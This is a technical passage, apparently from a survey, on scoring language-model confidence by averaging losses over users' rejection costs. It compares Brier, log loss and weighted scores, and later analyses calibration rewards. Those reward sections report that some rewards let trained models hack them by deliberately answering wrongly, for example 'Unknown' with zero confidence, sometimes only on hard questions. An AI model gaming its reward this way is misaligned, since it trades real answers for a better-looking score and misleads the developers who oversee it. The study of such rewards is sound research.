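A lower Brier score means a lower loss averaged over γ, but not necessarily at every γ. Suppose the answer "no" has a true probability of 0.92 and two reports give it confidences of 0.92 and 0.84. A user with γ = 0.1 would accept the answer under the first report, for an expected loss of 0.08, and reject it under the second, for a loss of 0.1. Picking one of the reports at random therefore gives an expected loss of 0.09, while averaging them gives a confidence of 0.88, so the user rejects the answer and the loss is 0.1. Yet averaging lowers the expected Brier score by 0.0016, a quarter of the squared gap between the reports.

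The example follows a construction by Chen and Li, who also looked for the effect in language models. They built 1,000 small problems in which the exact probability of an event can be calculated, then asked four model configurations for each probability in two equivalent ways. Averaging the two reports always gives an expected Brier score at least as good as picking one at random. But when they compared scores at individual rejection costs, using a grid of 99 values of γ, every configuration did better with averaging at some values and worse at others.

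However, the harm from averaging seems minor in these tests. At γ = 0.4, averaging made the score of one version of Qwen3.5-4B worse by 0.003, but deferring on every question would have beaten both methods there. Wherever both methods beat deferring on every question, the data were compatible with no harm. A user who knows γ still has a reason to look at the fixed-cost score as well.

### More than two classes

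Chen and Li warn that their identity does not extend to more than two classes. The combined score depends only on the probability attached to the answer, whereas the multiclass Brier score sums squared distances over all K classes, so it also depends on how the system divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

The multiclass Brier score agrees with the n = 1 score, up to a constant, only for a system that spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. Such a system puts probability c on its answer and (1 − c)/(K − 1) on each other class. Its multiclass Brier score is K/(K − 1) times (1 − c)² if the answer is right, and K/(K − 1) times (c² + 1 − 2/K) if it is wrong. These are the n = 1 scores on a different scale.

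A system choosing among three classes answers A and gives it probability 0.6. If it gives B and C 0.2 each, its multiclass Brier score is 1.04 whenever A is wrong. If it gives B 0.4 and C 0, the score is 0.72 when B is true and 1.52 when C is true. ECUAS_1 is 1.56 in all of these cases, because they are equally bad for a user who only accepts or rejects A.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) gives the general reason. It describes the multiclass Brier score and cross-entropy (the average log loss) as integrals over a family of costs, with weight covering every possible set of class probabilities. A single rejection cost varies along only one line, which is enough to cover those sets for two classes but not for three or more.

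### How n = 0 differs from log loss

The n = 0 version resembles log loss, and its formula for wrong answers contains the same term, −ln(1 − c). But it is a different score, and the two-class case shows why. To get log loss exactly, the weight has to be

w(γ) = 1/(γ(1 − γ)), for γ from 0 to 1/2.

For a right answer, the rejection cost γ cancels the γ in the weight 1/(γ(1 − γ)), and the integral of 1/(1 − γ) from 0 to 1 − c is −ln c. A wrong answer adds the total weight of the users who accept it, which is the integral of 1/(γ(1 − γ)) from 1 − c to 1/2, or ln c − ln(1 − c). The sum is −ln(1 − c), so the result is the log loss in both cases.

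At n = 0, the ECUAS weight has the factor 1/γ but lacks the factor 1/(1 − γ). The missing factor grows only from 1 to 2 as γ goes from 0 to 1/2, so the two scores are fairly close in the two-class case. In the table, log loss is divided by ln 2 so that both scores equal 1 at a confidence of 0.5.

| Confidence, two classes | n = 0, right | Log loss, right | n = 0, wrong | Log loss, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
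| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.7 | 0.600 | 0.515 | 1.622 | 1.737 |
| 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.152 | 3.419 | 3.322 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 7.844 | 6.644 |

Once both scores are on this scale, the n = 0 score puts relatively more weight on very low rejection costs and penalizes a confident error more. The classifier results also show the difference. For the recalibrated GPT-2 that had identical Brier and n = 1 scores, cross-entropy is 0.403 and the n = 0 score is 0.435. If one were a constant multiple of the other, dividing by the naive system's score would have made them equal.

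For free text the gap can be much larger. For a wrong answer, the n = 0 loss exceeds the log loss of the confidence by 1 − c. For a right answer, it is 1 − c instead of −ln c. These two values are nearly the same at high confidence (0.10 against 0.105 at c = 0.9) but very different at low confidence (0.99 against 4.61 at c = 0.01). So the n = 0 loss can be lower than the log loss only if the system gives right answers with low confidence.

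Estienne and colleagues tested Ministral-3-8B, among other models, on TriviaQA. With confidences from word probabilities, its log loss was 0.874 and its n = 0 score was 0.584. With written-out confidences, they were 0.579 and 0.594. Lower is better for both scores, so the written-out confidences were much better by log loss but slightly worse by n = 0. Someone who reads n = 0 as "log loss with the errors added" would get this comparison wrong.

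### Why the log-loss weight needs a cut-off

The obvious next step is to use the log-loss weight with more than two classes and integrate up to M = 1 − 1/K. A right answer still scores −ln c. For a wrong one, the upper end of the integral contributes ln(M/(1 − M)), which equals ln(K − 1), and the total is −ln(1 − c) + ln(K − 1). Over a test set, the score is

log loss of the confidences + ln(K − 1) × e.

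With two classes the extra charge is ln 1 = 0. It adds 2.2 to each error with ten classes, 6.9 with a thousand and 13.8 with a million. With unlimited K, every wrong answer has an infinite charge at any confidence, so all systems that make errors get the same infinite score. The infinite charge comes from users with γ near 1, for whom rejecting is almost as bad as being wrong. These users accept nearly everything, and the weight 1/(γ(1 − γ)) gives them an infinite total. The ECUAS weight at n = 0 avoids this because 1/γ stays close to 1 when γ is near 1.

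To use the log-loss weight on free text, the evaluator must stop the integral at a limit b below 1. Each error then receives an extra penalty of ln(b/(1 − b)), and any confidence below 1 − b counts as 1 − b. A limit of 0.9 adds 2.2 per error, the same as assuming ten possible answers, and a limit of 0.99 adds 4.6. At b = 1/2 the extra penalty is zero, and for confidences of at least 0.5 the score is just log loss. The choice of b therefore determines how heavily errors are penalized relative to poor confidences, and log loss itself doesn't determine that choice.

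A cut-off at the low end prevents infinite scores. If the integral starts at a small positive γ, such as 0.01, every confidence above 0.99 counts as 0.99. Wu and colleagues cut the range at both ends, at ε and 1 − ε. Flores and colleagues do the same for yes/no predictions, with limits that the evaluator chooses, for both the Brier score and log loss. They prove that the limited Brier score is still proper but no longer strictly proper, since it gives the same score to all confidences beyond the same limit. Scoring with a single rejection cost has the same fault, but here it affects only differences in confidence that would not change the decision of any user whose rejection cost is in the chosen range.

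## Choosing the weight, and why a high rejection cost leaves only the error rate

A cut-off removes some users from the score. Changing n is less drastic because it keeps every user and only shifts weight between those with low and high rejection costs. But if n is very large, almost all the weight falls on users for whom a rejection is about as bad as a wrong answer. These users accept practically every answer, so their loss depends only on how many answers are wrong, and the combined score becomes the error rate.

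### When no user rejects

Suppose the lowest confidence a system states on a test set is 0.5. A user with γ of 0.5 or more accepts everything, so coverage is 1 and the average cost is the error rate e. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't change this cost, and neither does changing the confidences, as long as they stay at 0.5 or above.

The γ at which only the error rate is left differs between systems. For a system that always states a confidence of 0.9, it is 0.1. γ must be at least M = 1 − 1/K to guarantee this for every possible system, and M is 1 for free text. So a leaderboard that ranks question-answering systems by accuracy alone ranks them for a user who would never reject an answer.

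The same limit holds for numerical predictions. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen et al., 2026) considers a model that predicts a number and states a variance for it. The user either relies on the number and incurs its squared error as a loss, or abstains at a fixed cost. If that cost is infinite, the user never abstains, and the average loss is the ordinary mean squared error, which does not depend on the stated variance.

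### The same limit for large n

The ECUAS weight is proportional to γ^(n−1). For n above 0, the share of the weight below a given γ is (γ/M)^n. In free text, half the weight lies above 0.5 at n = 1, above 0.71 at n = 2 and above 0.995 at n = 128.

The scores themselves show the effect. With unlimited K, a right answer scores (1 − c)^(n+1), and a wrong one scores the same plus

(n + 1)/n × (1 − (1 − c)^n).

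If c is above 0, the powers of 1 − c approach 0 as n grows, and (n + 1)/n approaches 1. The score therefore tends to 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, whatever the confidence, and the average score tends to the error rate e. With a fixed number of classes, the scale factor α makes the score for a wrong answer tend to 1/M. The average then tends to 2e for two classes and about 1.11e for ten, but the ranking of systems doesn't change.

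Estienne and colleagues point out that an answer with the lowest possible confidence is an exception. It scores 1 at every n, right or wrong, because users at every γ below M reject it. In free text the lowest confidence is 0, and at n = 128 the effect fades quickly above it. A right answer scores 0.27 at a confidence of 0.01 and 0.001 at 0.05.

Some systems give right answers with confidences near zero. In the trivia test, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether its own answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "True" as the confidence. The error rate was 0.064, but the score at n = 128 was 0.081. When the confidences came from word probabilities instead, the same answers scored 0.064. Seven or eight right answers out of 455 with confidences near zero would produce that gap of 0.017, and this is apparently what happened. An evaluator who wants the error rate should compute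 it directly rather than rely on a large n.

Another way to reach the limit is to add a fixed penalty for each wrong answer to a Brier score or log loss. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) notes that a larger penalty moves such a metric from measuring calibration toward counting errors. For a score on the confidence, the penalty is a weight on a rejection cost. A free-text user with γ = 1 accepts every answer and loses 1 for each error, so a penalty of 5 per error is equivalent to giving that user a weight of 5.

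### Two systems whose order depends on the weight

System A from the earlier example gets 10 percent of its answers wrong and always states a confidence of 0.9. Suppose we now compare it with a different system B, which gets 12 percent wrong but whose confidences better separate right answers from wrong ones. B states a confidence of 1 on 76 percent of the questions and gets all of those right. On the other 24 percent it states 0.5 and gets half of them wrong. Both systems are perfectly calibrated.

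A user with γ between 0.1 and 0.5 accepts all of A's answers, at an average cost of 0.1, and rejects B's doubtful answers, at an average cost of 0.24γ. The two costs are equal at γ = 0.1/0.24, or about 0.42.

| Rejection cost γ | Average cost of A | Average cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.100 | 0.120 |

When γ is 0.5 or higher, the user accepts everything from both systems, so each system's cost is its error rate. The combined score averages over the whole range of γ and depends on n.

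| n | Half the weight lies above | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no such point (the total is infinite) | 0.330 | 0.203 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.150 | 0.165 |
| 128 | 0.995 | 0.101 | 0.121 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.100 | 0.120 |

The order of A and B changes at an n of about 1.25. At n = 1, B has the better score, even though 58 percent of the weight lies above γ = 0.42, where A is better. B's lead is larger where it is ahead, reaching 0.076 at γ = 0.1, while A never leads by more than 0.02.

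Each ranking is correct for some users. B is the better choice for an editor who can look up a date for a tenth of what it costs to print a wrong one. A is better for someone who is harmed almost as much by having no answer as by having a wrong one, and B's more informative confidences are of no use to that person.

### The price of a misstated confidence

The weight also determines how much a system loses by misstating its confidence. Let r be the true probability that an answer is wrong and u the stated one, so that u = 1 − c. In these terms, the penalty for misstatement from the previous section is

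| ∫ (γ − r) w(γ) dγ, from r to u |,

where the bars mean the absolute value. For free text this works out as u − r − r ln(u/r) at n = 0 and (u − r)² at n = 1.

Suppose the true error probability is 0.10. The table gives the penalty for stating 0.01, which overstates confidence by 0.09, and for stating 0.19, which understates it by the same amount.

| n | Stated error probability 0.01 | Stated error probability 0.19 |
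|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.140 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0019 |

At n = 0, the rule penalizes overconfidence five times as much as an equal amount of underconfidence. At n = 1 it penalizes the two equally, and at n = 2 it penalizes underconfidence more. This makes sense because the users who carry most of the weight at n = 2 have a high rejection cost, so they lose more when a system's excessive doubt leads them to reject good answers.

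If system A stated a confidence of 0.99 instead of 0.9, its score at n = 0 would rise from 0.330 to 0.470, about as much as if it kept its confidence at 0.9 and made six more errors per 100 answers. At n = 1 its score would rise only from 0.190 to 0.198, equivalent to about half an error more per 100 answers. In the limit of large n the misstatement doesn't affect the score, so a developer who used only that score to improve the system would have no reason to work on its confidences.

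### Rankings of real systems

Image classifiers show the same dependence on n. Estienne and colleagues scored two neural networks, ResNet20 and VGG19, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. ResNet20 got about 7.4 percent of the images wrong and VGG19 about 6.1 percent. The table again gives each score as a share of the naive system's.

| | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
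| ResNet20, original confidences | 0.2368 | 0.1407 | 0.0829 |
| VGG19, original confidences | 0.3118 | 0.1268 | 0.0682 |
| ResNet20, recalibrated | 0.1900 | 0.1364 | 0.0845 |
| VGG19, recalibrated | 0.1804 | 0.1165 | 0.0689 |

With the original confidences, ResNet20 scores better at n = 0, and VGG19 scores better at n = 1 and n = 128. The researchers think VGG19, which is a hundred times larger, overfitted its training data and became overconfident. The n = 0 score penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the n = 1 score does, and the n = 128 score hardly penalizes it.

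After recalibration, VGG19 is better at all three values of n, so a developer who can recalibrate would pick it regardless. The choice of n matters most to someone who has to use the confidences without correcting them. A third network in the same test, RepVGG, beat both others at every n in the table, with and without recalibration, so a buyer who could have it would not need to choose an n.

The conflict also appears between two ways of getting a confidence from one language model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the trivia questions, word probabilities scored 0.213 at n = 0 and written-out confidences scored 0.503. At n = 1 the order reversed, and word probabilities scored 0.121 and written-out confidences 0.113. This reversal is weak evidence of a conflict, because about two errors among the 455 questions would account for the difference at n = 1. The difference at n = 0 is much larger, but it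 could also depend on a few answers, because the score there penalizes confident errors so heavily.

### The case for n = 0

Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. When an error is much more harmful than a rejection, γ is small by definition, and n = 0 gives small rejection costs the most weight. It gives γ = 0.01 fifty times the weight of γ = 0.5, whereas n = 1 weights them equally.

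Adding up users' losses in money gives another reason. The combined score counts an error as 1 for every user, whether it costs them 100 dollars or 100,000. To get the total in dollars, we multiply each user's score by what an error costs that user. Suppose the users' rejection costs γ, on this scale, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If an error costs every user the same number of dollars, the total is proportional to the n = 1 score. If a rejection costs every user the same, say 20 dollars for looking something up, an error costs 20/γ dollars, so the weight is proportional to 1/γ and the total is proportional to the n = 0 score. This makes n = 0 the natural choice for a service whose users all have the same fallback but face very different harm from errors.

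High stakes do not always mean a low γ. In a hospital, a wrong answer may injure a patient, but a rejected answer may delay treatment or occupy a specialist. If the rejection does a fifth as much harm as the error, γ is 0.2, and a score that concentrates on much smaller values of γ does not fit that hospital.

The n = 0 weight has no lower limit either. It gives the range from 0.1 to 1 the same weight as the range from 0.01 to 0.1, the range from 0.001 to 0.01, and so on. A user with γ = 0.001 rejects every answer with a confidence below 0.999, and few real users may be that cautious. Such cautious users hardly affect the comparison of A and B, where users with γ below 0.01 account for only 0.008 of the 0.127 difference at n = 0. But if a system gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9999, users with γ between 0.0001 and 0.001 add as much to the score as users with γ between 0.1 and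 1.

Schneider and colleagues object to this kind of weight. They show that, for numerical predictions, the log loss corresponds to a weight that falls with the square of the abstention cost, which they call pathological because it emphasizes almost negligible costs. The n = 0 weight falls more slowly, but the objection still partly applies. When the rejection cost is near zero, rejecting everything does little harm, and the quality of the confidences matters least.

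### Every weight is a guess about users

The same objection applies in some form to every n. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) raises it about yes/no risk scores, such as a lender's estimate of how likely a borrower is to default. The Brier score counts a decision threshold of 90 percent as much as one of 5 percent, even for someone who uses only one of them. Similarly, the n = 1 score gives a user with γ = 0.9 as much weight as one with γ = 0.05, so a system may get the best score because it does well at values of γ that no actual user has.

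The family also cannot make the weight peak at an intermediate γ, because the weight only rises or only falls with γ, except at n = 1, where it is flat. If most users have a γ of about 0.1, no value of n puts the peak there. At n = 0.3, half the weight lies below 0.1, but the peak is still at zero.

Stating a weight is still better than going back to the error rate, because readers can at least judge whether the weight fits them. Using the error rate means assuming that nobody ever rejects anything.

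The guess may not need to be very accurate. Schneider and colleagues ranked ten models on each of five datasets of numerical predictions, using a score whose weight on abstention costs peaked at 0.1 (as a share of the data's variance). They compared this ranking with the models' losses at costs drawn from distributions that peaked at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The agreement weakened somewhat for the two larger shifts, but the score remained among the best predictors of the losses.

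Their case study of a wind farm is less encouraging. The farm's operator bids to sell electricity a day ahead and can hold back when the forecast is too uncertain. The researchers measured how well each score's ranking of the models matched their ranking by earnings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The median was 0.16 for their own scores, −0.16 for the log loss and 0.09 for mean squared error. Even 0.16 is weak agreement, and for both of their scores the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile included zero. A score with a sensible weight can still rank models poorly if the real decision has a different structure.

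### Building a weight from known costs

If the evaluator knows the range of users' costs, they can base the weight on that range. Suppose a publisher employs many editors like the one with the Suez caption. A wrong date always costs 200 dollars in correction slips, while looking up a date costs between 10 and 40 dollars, depending on the subject. The rejection costs therefore lie between a = 0.05 and b = 0.2. If the publisher has no reason to think some values in this range are more common than others, the weight can be 1/(b − a) inside the range and zero outside.

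To compute the score, take the stated error probability, 1 − c, and move it to the nearer limit if it lies outside the range. Call the result v. Then the scores are

- right: (v² − a²)/(2(b − a))
- wrong: the same, plus (b − v)/(b − a).

System A scores 0.092 and B scores 0.030. Because this weight adds up to 1, multiplying each score by 200 dollars gives the average cost per question, which is about 18 dollars for A and 6 for B. Rejecting everything would cost 25. A does better on the n = 2 score, so a publisher relying on that score would have chosen the system that costs three times as much.

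A medical example from Flores and colleagues shows how much the range can matter. The only choices are to treat or not to treat, with no option to reject, but the averaging over costs is the same. Guidelines for preventing breast cancer often recommend the drug tamoxifen when a patient's risk is above a threshold, and proposed thresholds run from 1.66 to 3 percent. The researchers compared four risk models, one of which they had trained to do well around a threshold of 2 percent. That model had the worst Brier score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others), but the best between 1.66 and 3 percent (0.000545, against 0.000662). Moderate changes to the limits did not alter the result.

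Schneider and colleagues prefer a smooth curve to an interval with sharp ends. Their procedure starts with the decisions users will make and the possible range of the costs. The evaluator then chooses a family of curves, places the peak at a typical cost and sets the width according to how sure they are of that cost. One curve they use is the beta distribution with parameters 2 and 10, which peaks at 0.1. They check it by asking whether its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles (0.033, 0.148 and 0.364) describe plausible users. If these are read as values of γ, they would describe users for whom an error is about 30, 7 and 3 times as bad as a rejection. They also advise repeating the evaluation with a different curve, such as one with the peak moved by half its value.

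With this curve as the weight, A scores 0.088 and B 0.040, so the publisher's choice would not change. Flores and colleagues argue for the plain interval because practitioners can seldom justify the width of a beta distribution but can often say which costs are unrealistically low or high. The plain interval seems the better starting point when the costs come from a short conversation with users. The smooth curve has an advantage if the interval's limits are doubtful, since it is strictly proper and still gives some weight to users whose costs fall outside them.

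The evaluator should fix the weight, whatever its shape, before seeing the scores. Anyone free to choose between n = 1 and n = 2 afterwards could make either A or B the winner. For a related reason, Schneider and colleagues refuse to tune the weight on data. Tuning would find the weight that makes a particular model look good rather than the one that describes the users.

### Reporting several values

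If nobody knows who the users will be, a benchmark can report the scores for n = 0 and n = 1 along with the error rate. If the same system does best on all three, that is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the system is better for every user. If different systems do best, the choice depends on γ, and the most useful addition is a plot of the average cost at each rejection cost.

Forecasters use a similar plot, the Murphy diagram, which shows a forecaster's average loss at each decision threshold. The area under the curve is the forecaster's overall score, so the plot shows which thresholds make that score good or bad. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares two invented forecasters who predict the time until an event. The optimistic forecaster does better when all thresholds up to 6 months have equal weight, but the pessimistic one does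 better when the equal weighting extends to 12 months.

In such a plot, the curves for systems A and B cross at γ = 0.42. A user who can say only that a wrong answer is at least three times as bad as no answer has a γ of at most 0.33. This is below the crossing, so the user can choose B without picking an exact weight.

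## How calibration and accuracy can be combined without rewarding wrong answers

The combined score never rewards a system for making an answer worse, whatever weight it uses, but a score based only on confidence can. Suppose a system is asked what year the Suez Canal opened and answers "Tuesday" with a confidence of 0. Its Brier score and log loss are both 0, the best possible, because the answer is wrong and the system gave it no chance of being right.

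An honest attempt scores worse. If the system answers 1869, has a 0.7 chance of being right and states 0.7, its expected Brier score is 0.21. Both scores are proper, so the system can't gain by misstating its confidence in a given answer. But it also chooses the answer, which determines the event it is scored on. A weather forecaster who could choose the place would likewise get a near-perfect score by forecasting no snow in the Sahara every day.

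The fault is a serious problem for a language model trained to produce both the answer and the confidence. It does no harm when the program that states the confidence can't change the answer, so a separate program that estimates the chance that a finished answer is right can safely be trained on either score. The fault also doesn't arise when there are two possible answers and the evaluator rules out confidences below 0.5, because a system then can't give the less likely answer and also say that it is less likely.

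### Three conditions for a safe reward

Training usually maximises a reward, so higher is better here. Tan and colleagues describe a reward by two functions of the confidence c, with f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. They call a reward "non-hackable" if honest confidence earns the most and an honest system earns more whenever its answers are more likely to be right.

They prove that, for smooth f and g, a reward is non-hackable over the whole range from 0 to 1 exactly when it meets three conditions:

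1. f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c at every c. Call this common value h(c).
2. h(c) is never positive.
3. As c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

If h(c) is negative everywhere, both incentives are strict, so any misstatement and any loss of effort lowers the expected reward.

A system that is right with probability p and states confidence c has an expected score of p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c). For honesty to give the best expected score, the slope with respect to c must be zero at c = p, so p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0, which rearranges to condition 1. At a confidence of 0.8, for example, right answers are four times as common as wrong ones, so a small rise in confidence must lower the score for a wrong answer by four times as much as it raises the score for a right one.

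A zero slope could also mark the stated confidence with the lowest expected reward, but the second condition rules this out. The slope of the expected reward at any c is (c − p) h(c). If h is negative, the expected reward rises until c reaches p and falls afterwards.

A confidence-only score fails the third condition. A system that honestly reports its probability p of being right earns p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p) on average. The slope of this expression is f(p) − g(p), because condition 1 makes the other terms cancel, so a small increase in p changes the average reward in proportion to the gap between the two rewards. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, the gap is smallest near zero confidence, and checking it there is enough. For the Brier score alone, the gap at confidence c is 2c − 1, which is negative below 0.5, so a system in that range gains by making its answers worse.

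Differentiating the combined score shows that h(c) is minus the weight on users whose rejection cost is 1 − c, for whom accepting and rejecting are equally good at confidence c. Condition 2 therefore means that no user has a negative weight. The gap f(c) − g(c) is the total weight of the users who accept the answer, which can't be negative either, so the combined score meets all three conditions.

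Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every non-hackable reward is an average of Kalai and colleagues' marks over thresholds, plus one fixed amount for a right answer and another for a wrong answer. The amount for a wrong answer is no larger than the amount for a right one, and any difference between them acts as weight on a user who never rejects.

### How much weight calibration can have

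The simplest repair is to pay 1 for a right answer and subtract k times the Brier score:

- right: f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)²
- wrong: g(c) = −kc²

At the same confidence c, the reward for a correct answer minus the reward for a wrong one is 1 − k + 2kc. This difference is 1 − k at zero confidence, so a wrong answer never earns more than a correct one if k is at most 1, but can at low confidence if k is larger.

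At k = 2, an honest system with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 2p(1 − p), or 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 scores 0, so it has a higher expected score than an honest answer whenever the system's best answer is more likely wrong than right. For other values of k above 1, this happens when p is below 1 − 1/k.

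The table compares the expected reward for an honest best effort under several reward functions. "Correctness" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the last row uses a reward discussed below. A wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0 in every row, so wherever the entry is negative, a system earns more by deliberately giving such an answer than by making an honest best effort.

| Reward | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
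|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus Brier score | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | −0.08 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness − log loss | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Correctness − Brier | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

At k = 2 the reward is lowest at p = 0.25. Below that point, any slightly worse answer raises the reward. Between 0.25 and 0.5, a slightly worse answer lowers the reward and only a thoroughly wrong one raises it. A model that changes its behaviour gradually might never get from 0.4 to 0, but one that happens to try "Unknown" with confidence 0 a few times would get a higher reward for it.

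Log loss is harder to repair because no fixed bonus for correctness is large enough. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) showed that the bonus must be at least the most a right answer can score below a wrong one at the same confidence. That gap is at most 1 for the Brier score, but for log loss it is ln((1 − c)/c) at confidence c, which grows without limit as c approaches 0. With a bonus of 1, a calibrated system can raise its expected score by making its answer slightly less likely to be right if its confidence is below about 0.27. If its confidence is below about 0.65, it can raise its expected score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence.

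Clipping the confidences, so that any confidence below a floor counts as the floor, removes the problem if the floor is high enough for the bonus. With a bonus of 1, the floor must be at least about 0.27. With a floor of 0.01, the bonus must be at least ln 99, or about 4.6, which is the extra penalty per error found earlier for a log-loss weight that stops at γ = 0.99. A developer who clips at 0.01 only to avoid infinite losses, and keeps the bonus at 1, still rewards deliberately wrong answers.

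Sometimes a developer wants a model to give up when its chance of being right is low. Tan and colleagues propose starting with a safe reward and subtracting from f and g their values at a chosen threshold s, so that extra effort doesn't raise the expected reward when that chance is below s. But giving up altogether then becomes the better choice even for some probabilities above s. If the starting reward is correctness minus the Brier score, an honest answer with probability p earns (p − s)² on average and a wrong answer with confidence 0 earns s², so giving up earns more for any p below 2s. A developer who sets s to 0.3 might not expect the model to give up on questions it would get right 55 percent of the time.

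### The combined score as a reward

Subtracting the combined score from 1 turns it into a reward without changing how it ranks systems. With an unlimited number of possible answers, the results are

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − score at n = 1 | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² |
| 1 − score at n = 0 | c | c + ln(1 − c) |

The reward in the first row is correctness minus the Brier score. Damani and colleagues use it in a training method they call RLCR ("reinforcement learning with calibration rewards"). The second row is a reward that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid and credit to Sean Wu and others. It has this name because its expected value at low confidence is about half that of the RLCR reward, while near certainty it penalizes wrong answers as log loss does.

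The hybrid is safe, unlike correctness minus log loss. A right answer with confidence c earns c under the hybrid, so it never earns less than 0. Under correctness minus log loss, it earns 1 + ln c, which has no lower limit. At the same confidence, a right answer earns more than a wrong one by −ln(1 − c) under the hybrid and by 2c under the RLCR reward. Both differences are zero at zero confidence and grow as confidence rises.

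Since the gap starts at zero, giving calibration any more weight relative to correctness would make either reward unsafe. In the family that subtracts k times the Brier score, the n = 1 score corresponds to k = 1, the largest safe value. With a smaller k, each right answer earns a fixed bonus of 1 − k, which moves the reward towards plain accuracy.

### What models learned from safe and unsafe rewards

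Even when a reward favors sabotage, a model may not learn it, because it must first discover during training that sabotage increases its reward. Tan and colleagues tested this mainly on Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small open language model. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Training ran for 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight responses to each question. Among runs on the same data, the reward was the only planned difference.

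Two of the datasets, BigMath and DeepMath, contain mathematics problems. A third, a modified version of HotpotQA, contains factual questions, each with several short texts. The researchers removed two texts at random from each question. Both removed texts were irrelevant on the easy questions, and both were needed for the answer on the hard ones. The table shows the percentage of test answers that were correct.

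| Reward | BigMath, all | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4 | 53.1 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| Minus Brier score | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minus log loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 67.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Correctness − log loss | 63.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness − Brier | 66.8 | 51.1 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
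| Brier-log hybrid | 66.8 | 33.1 | 29.2 | 61.1 | 19.2 |

Training on either of the two confidence-only rewards left the model unable to answer questions correctly. On BigMath, the model trained on the Brier score alone got practically every question wrong, but its Brier score was 0.0002, against 0.317 for the model trained on correctness alone. Lower is better, so the Brier score favors the worse model. The combined score at n = 1, where lower is also better, favors the model trained on correctness. That model scores 0.64, while the model trained on the Brier score gets 1.00, the same as a system whose answers everyone rejects.

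The results for k = 2 varied more between datasets. On DeepMath, the model collapsed completely. Near the end of such failed runs, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On BigMath, the model lost almost nothing, and its combined score at n = 1 was slightly better than that of the model trained with the safe k = 1 (0.472 against 0.485). Testing k = 2 only on BigMath would therefore not have revealed the risk of collapse.

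The theory predicts the incentive but not whether a model will act on it. On the hardest third of BigMath, a model trained for correctness gets 32 percent right, so sabotage should raise the expected score on many of those questions at k = 2, yet accuracy stayed at 32 percent. On DeepMath, the model gave up even on easy questions, about half of which it could have learned to answer. Results on the modified HotpotQA fit the theory best. At k = 2, the model lost 16 percent of its right answers on easy questions, 45 percent on medium ones and 54 percent on hard ones. This selective failure is easier to miss than a collapse because overall accuracy can still look respectable.

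In one of the runs, the researchers also tested the repair for log loss. They multiplied the loss by 0.19 so that a bonus of 1 was large enough even at the lowest confidence the model could state, about 0.005. Accuracy was about the same as with the correctness reward, including on DeepMath (53.3 percent on easy questions and 42.6 percent on hard ones).

Safe rewards also reduced overconfidence. On BigMath, the average confidence of the model trained only on correctness was 32 percentage points above its accuracy. The excess was 2 points with the RLCR reward and half a point with the hybrid reward.

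The hybrid's accuracy losses on DeepMath are an exception to Tan and colleagues' claim that the safe rewards and the correctness reward led to largely similar accuracy. They tested a series of safe rewards with increasingly heavy penalties for overconfidence, ending with the hybrid. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the losses, because the reward with the next heaviest penalty had the second-lowest accuracy of the series on DeepMath.

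A likelier reason is that the theorem guarantees only the direction of the incentive, not its size. For a model with a 0.1 chance of being right, a small improvement in that chance raises the expected reward by about 0.1 times the improvement under the hybrid, 0.2 times under the RLCR reward and 1 times under the correctness reward. The penalty for a wrong answer at the highest confidence the model can state is 4.3 under the hybrid and about 1 under the RLCR reward. A model that starts out overconfident on hard problems may therefore learn mostly to lower its confidence. If so, adding a fixed bonus for right answers should help, and the reward would remain safe. A developer can also train with one weight and evaluate with another, so preferring n = 0 for evaluation is no reason to train on the hybrid.

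### RLCR and its alternatives

Damani and colleagues tested the RLCR reward on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the texts needed to answer them. After each answer, the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then stated a confidence.

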